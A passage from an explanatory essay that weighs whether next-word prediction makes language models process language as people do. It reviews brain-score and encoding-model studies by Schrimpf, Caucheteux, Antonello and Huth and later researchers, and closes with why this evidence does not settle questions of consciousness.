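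The third premise is false as a general rule. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can both add 47 and 38, but they use different methods. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found the same of GPT-2 and Pythia. Language models also remember far more than readers do, and garden-path sentences surprise them far less. A brain-imaging study reported in *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that models and people differ in how they organise the meanings of sentences that depend on word order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

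Bender (2026) objects to comparisons of this kind for another reason. *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* lists the "computational metaphor" among the ways in which AI research and marketing dehumanise people. The comparison could harm people in this way even if it were accurate.

These points are evidence against the words "as people do" in B's conclusion, but they do not show that models lack understanding. Alexander's weaker claim still holds, because prediction alone does not distinguish people from models.

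### Comparing models with brain activity

Supporters of B could try to show that prediction leads brains and models to similar computations. In the best-known attempt, *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues gave 43 models, from simple word vectors to transformers, texts that people had read or heard during brain recordings. Two sets of recordings came from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen every second or two, and one came from electrodes on the surface of the brain.

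Schrimpf and colleagues used an encoding model like the one Goldstein and colleagues used, but estimated brain activity from a layer's activations, the numbers the layer produces as the network processes the text. They divided the correlation between estimated and recorded activity by a ceiling, the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows, to get the model's "brain score". The table shows this score for the largest version of GPT-2, which did best overall. The last column is the score multiplied by the ceiling.

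| Recordings | Ceiling | Brain score | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading short passages | 0.32 | close to 100% | about 0.32 |
| Electrodes, reading single sentences | 0.17 | close to 100% | about 0.17 |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 0.20 | 32% | about 0.06 |

The near-perfect scores are not very impressive because they are measured against a low ceiling. A correlation of 0.32 means the estimates account for about 10% of the variation in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10), and the other 90% counts as noise. For stories, which are closest to everyday language, GPT-2 fell well short of even a low ceiling.

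The most relevant result is that models that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on the other language tasks tested, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is "optimized for predictive processing".

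A correlation of 0.44 leaves about four fifths of the differences between models unexplained. The models differed in size and design as well as in how well they predicted, and Schrimpf and colleagues had not trained them to differ in one respect at a time. They acknowledge that engineers developed most such networks with word prediction in mind, which makes its influence hard to isolate. A further difficulty is that, in their data, the largest GPT-2 averaged a score of about 51% with random weights, before it had learned anything about word order.

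Feghhi and Hadidi (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, re-analysed the same recordings and found that, on the passages, untrained models accounted for no more of the brain activity than each sentence's length and its position in the passage. Those two features, together with static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context, explained most of the trained models' scores as well. Only a small remainder depended on the sense a word had in its context and on sentence structure. They also warn against shuffling the data before splitting it into fitting and testing sets, because neighbouring sentences from one passage can then end up in both.

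### Looking eight words ahead

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, asked whether the brain predicts further ahead than language models do. They used fMRI recordings of 304 people, who had listened to an average of about 26 minutes of stories. They first estimated brain activity from GPT-2's activations for the current word. The correlation between estimated and recorded activity reached 0.23 in the best area, about 60% of the maximum the noise allowed. They then added GPT-2's activations for a window of seven later words and measured how much the estimates improved.

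The improvement was largest when the window ended eight words after the current one, or about three seconds later. On average the brain score rose by 23%. The most helpful words were further ahead for areas at the front of the brain than for areas in the temporal lobe, which process speech sounds and words. Caucheteux and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain predicts at several levels at once, with higher levels predicting further ahead.

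People can hardly be predicting exact words that far ahead, since even the next word is usually hard to guess. A general topic would be easier to anticipate, but topics persist. If a story is about fishing now, it will probably still be about fishing in three seconds, so the later words carry information about what the listener has already heard. Schönmann and colleagues identified this problem in recordings made before a word begins.

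As a check, Caucheteux and colleagues replaced the real future words with words that GPT-2 had generated, and the improvement was smaller but similar. Like GPT-2's top candidates in the study by Goldstein and colleagues, these words were based only on the preceding text, so the result fits equally well with a listener who predicts and one who is still processing the earlier words.

Their last experiment is harder to dismiss because it changed the training objective. They trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia, both to predict the next word and to predict its own middle-layer representation of the word eight positions ahead. This model matched activity in some frontal and parietal areas a little over 2% better than GPT-2 trained further on the next word alone. The gain is small, and it might arise because the model learned to represent the topic of a passage more strongly, which could improve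 the match whether or not the brain predicts.

### Prediction or useful features

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer another explanation for why good predictors match the brain. To predict the next word well, a network has to pick up grammar, topic, word meanings and much else. The brain needs the same information to understand language, even if its objective isn't prediction, so a network that learned this information for some other purpose should match the brain just as well.

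Antonello and Huth tested this with 97 representations of language, most of them layers from networks trained on various tasks, including translation and labelling parts of speech. They used fMRI recordings of five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They measured how well each representation estimated brain activity and correlated this with three other properties.

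| Property of the representation | Correlation with fit to the brain |
|---|---|
| How well it predicts the next word | 0.85 |
| How well it transfers to the other 96 representations | 0.86 |
| How well it transfers to a layer of an English-to-German translation network | 0.78 |

The first row reproduces Schrimpf and colleagues' finding more strongly. The second shows that general usefulness explains the fit equally well. The third shows why the first correlation doesn't prove that the brain's objective is to predict words. By the same reasoning, the third correlation would be nearly as good a proof that the brain's objective is to translate English into German, a language that none of the five listeners spoke fluently.

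They also compared the 12 layers of the smallest version of GPT-2. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth matched the brain better. Adding the last layer to the ninth explained no more brain activity anywhere in the cortex. If the brain computed next-word predictions as GPT-2 does, the last layer should have explained activity in some area that the ninth could not.

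This second test counts against the prediction of exact words more than against prediction in general. The last layer is specialised for choosing among tokens, but experiments with readers suggest that people mostly anticipate features of meaning, which a middle layer may represent better. Antonello and Huth consider this kind of reply too vague, because a theory of "conceptual" prediction has to specify what would refute it. They claim only that encoding models have not shown that the brain predicts, and do not regard their results as evidence that it doesn't.

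### Comparisons since 2025

Later studies mostly suggest a weaker link between how well a model predicts words and how well it matches the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports Hosseini and colleagues' finding that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, match the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in word prediction did not improve the match. The paper also describes work by Merlin and Toneva, who found that some of the match remained after they controlled for prediction accuracy and information about individual words.

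*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers trained BERT, a transformer that had learned to fill in hidden words, to reduce the match between its activations and brain recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*. The match dropped significantly for six participants, with no significant change in how well the model predicted words. A network can therefore predict words about equally well with internal representations that are less like the brain's, which B's third premise rules out.

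How well a model matches human brain activity depends on what it has learned as well as on its training task. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), models trained to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences had brain scores of at most 0.03, against 0.23 for the worst model trained on text. This is unsurprising, since protein sequences contain no information about English.

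Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models matched activity in similar brain areas in all three languages. But static word vectors often did as well as context-sensitive ones, and the match hardly changed from one layer to the next. Surprisal did not follow the same pattern across layers as the match with brain activity. Yang and colleagues conclude that models and brains probably share information about word meanings, but that the match is weak evidence of shared computation.

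*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) gives B its best recent support. It compared the order of a model's layers with the timing of brain responses to each word, and the two corresponded more closely in larger models and with longer contexts. A shared store of word meanings would not obviously produce this resemblance between processes. The finding conflicts less with Yang and colleagues' results than it might seem, because fMRI takes one image every two seconds, too slow to follow the stages of processing a single word. However, the correspondence held for both the most and the least expected words, so it may have little to do with whether the listener predicted the word.

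The broadest negative result, from Jia's *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), is also the least secure. The paper applied strict tests to several sets of brain recordings, and controls such as random numbers or time-shifted activations explained every apparent match between models and brains. But even before the controls, only 35 of the 414 basic comparisons gave a positive correlation, whereas other laboratories routinely find them. The analysis may have been poor at detecting matches between models and brains, although it did detect similarities between brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

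### Consciousness

None of this evidence settles whether a system is conscious. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that models understand, but separates this from phenomenal consciousness, the first-person experience of what it is like to be someone. The research on prediction supports keeping the two questions separate. People pre-activate the meanings of words without noticing, so prediction does not require an experience of predicting, and a model's ability to predict is not a sign that it has experience. Nor do differences between how models and people predict show that models lack experience, because researchers do not agree on which features of the brain's processing consciousness depends on. The experiments could not have identified those features, since they compared expected words with unexpected ones in people who were conscious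 throughout. A high brain score is not evidence of consciousness either, because it measures only how well something correlates with brain activity, and even sentence length correlates with brain activity.
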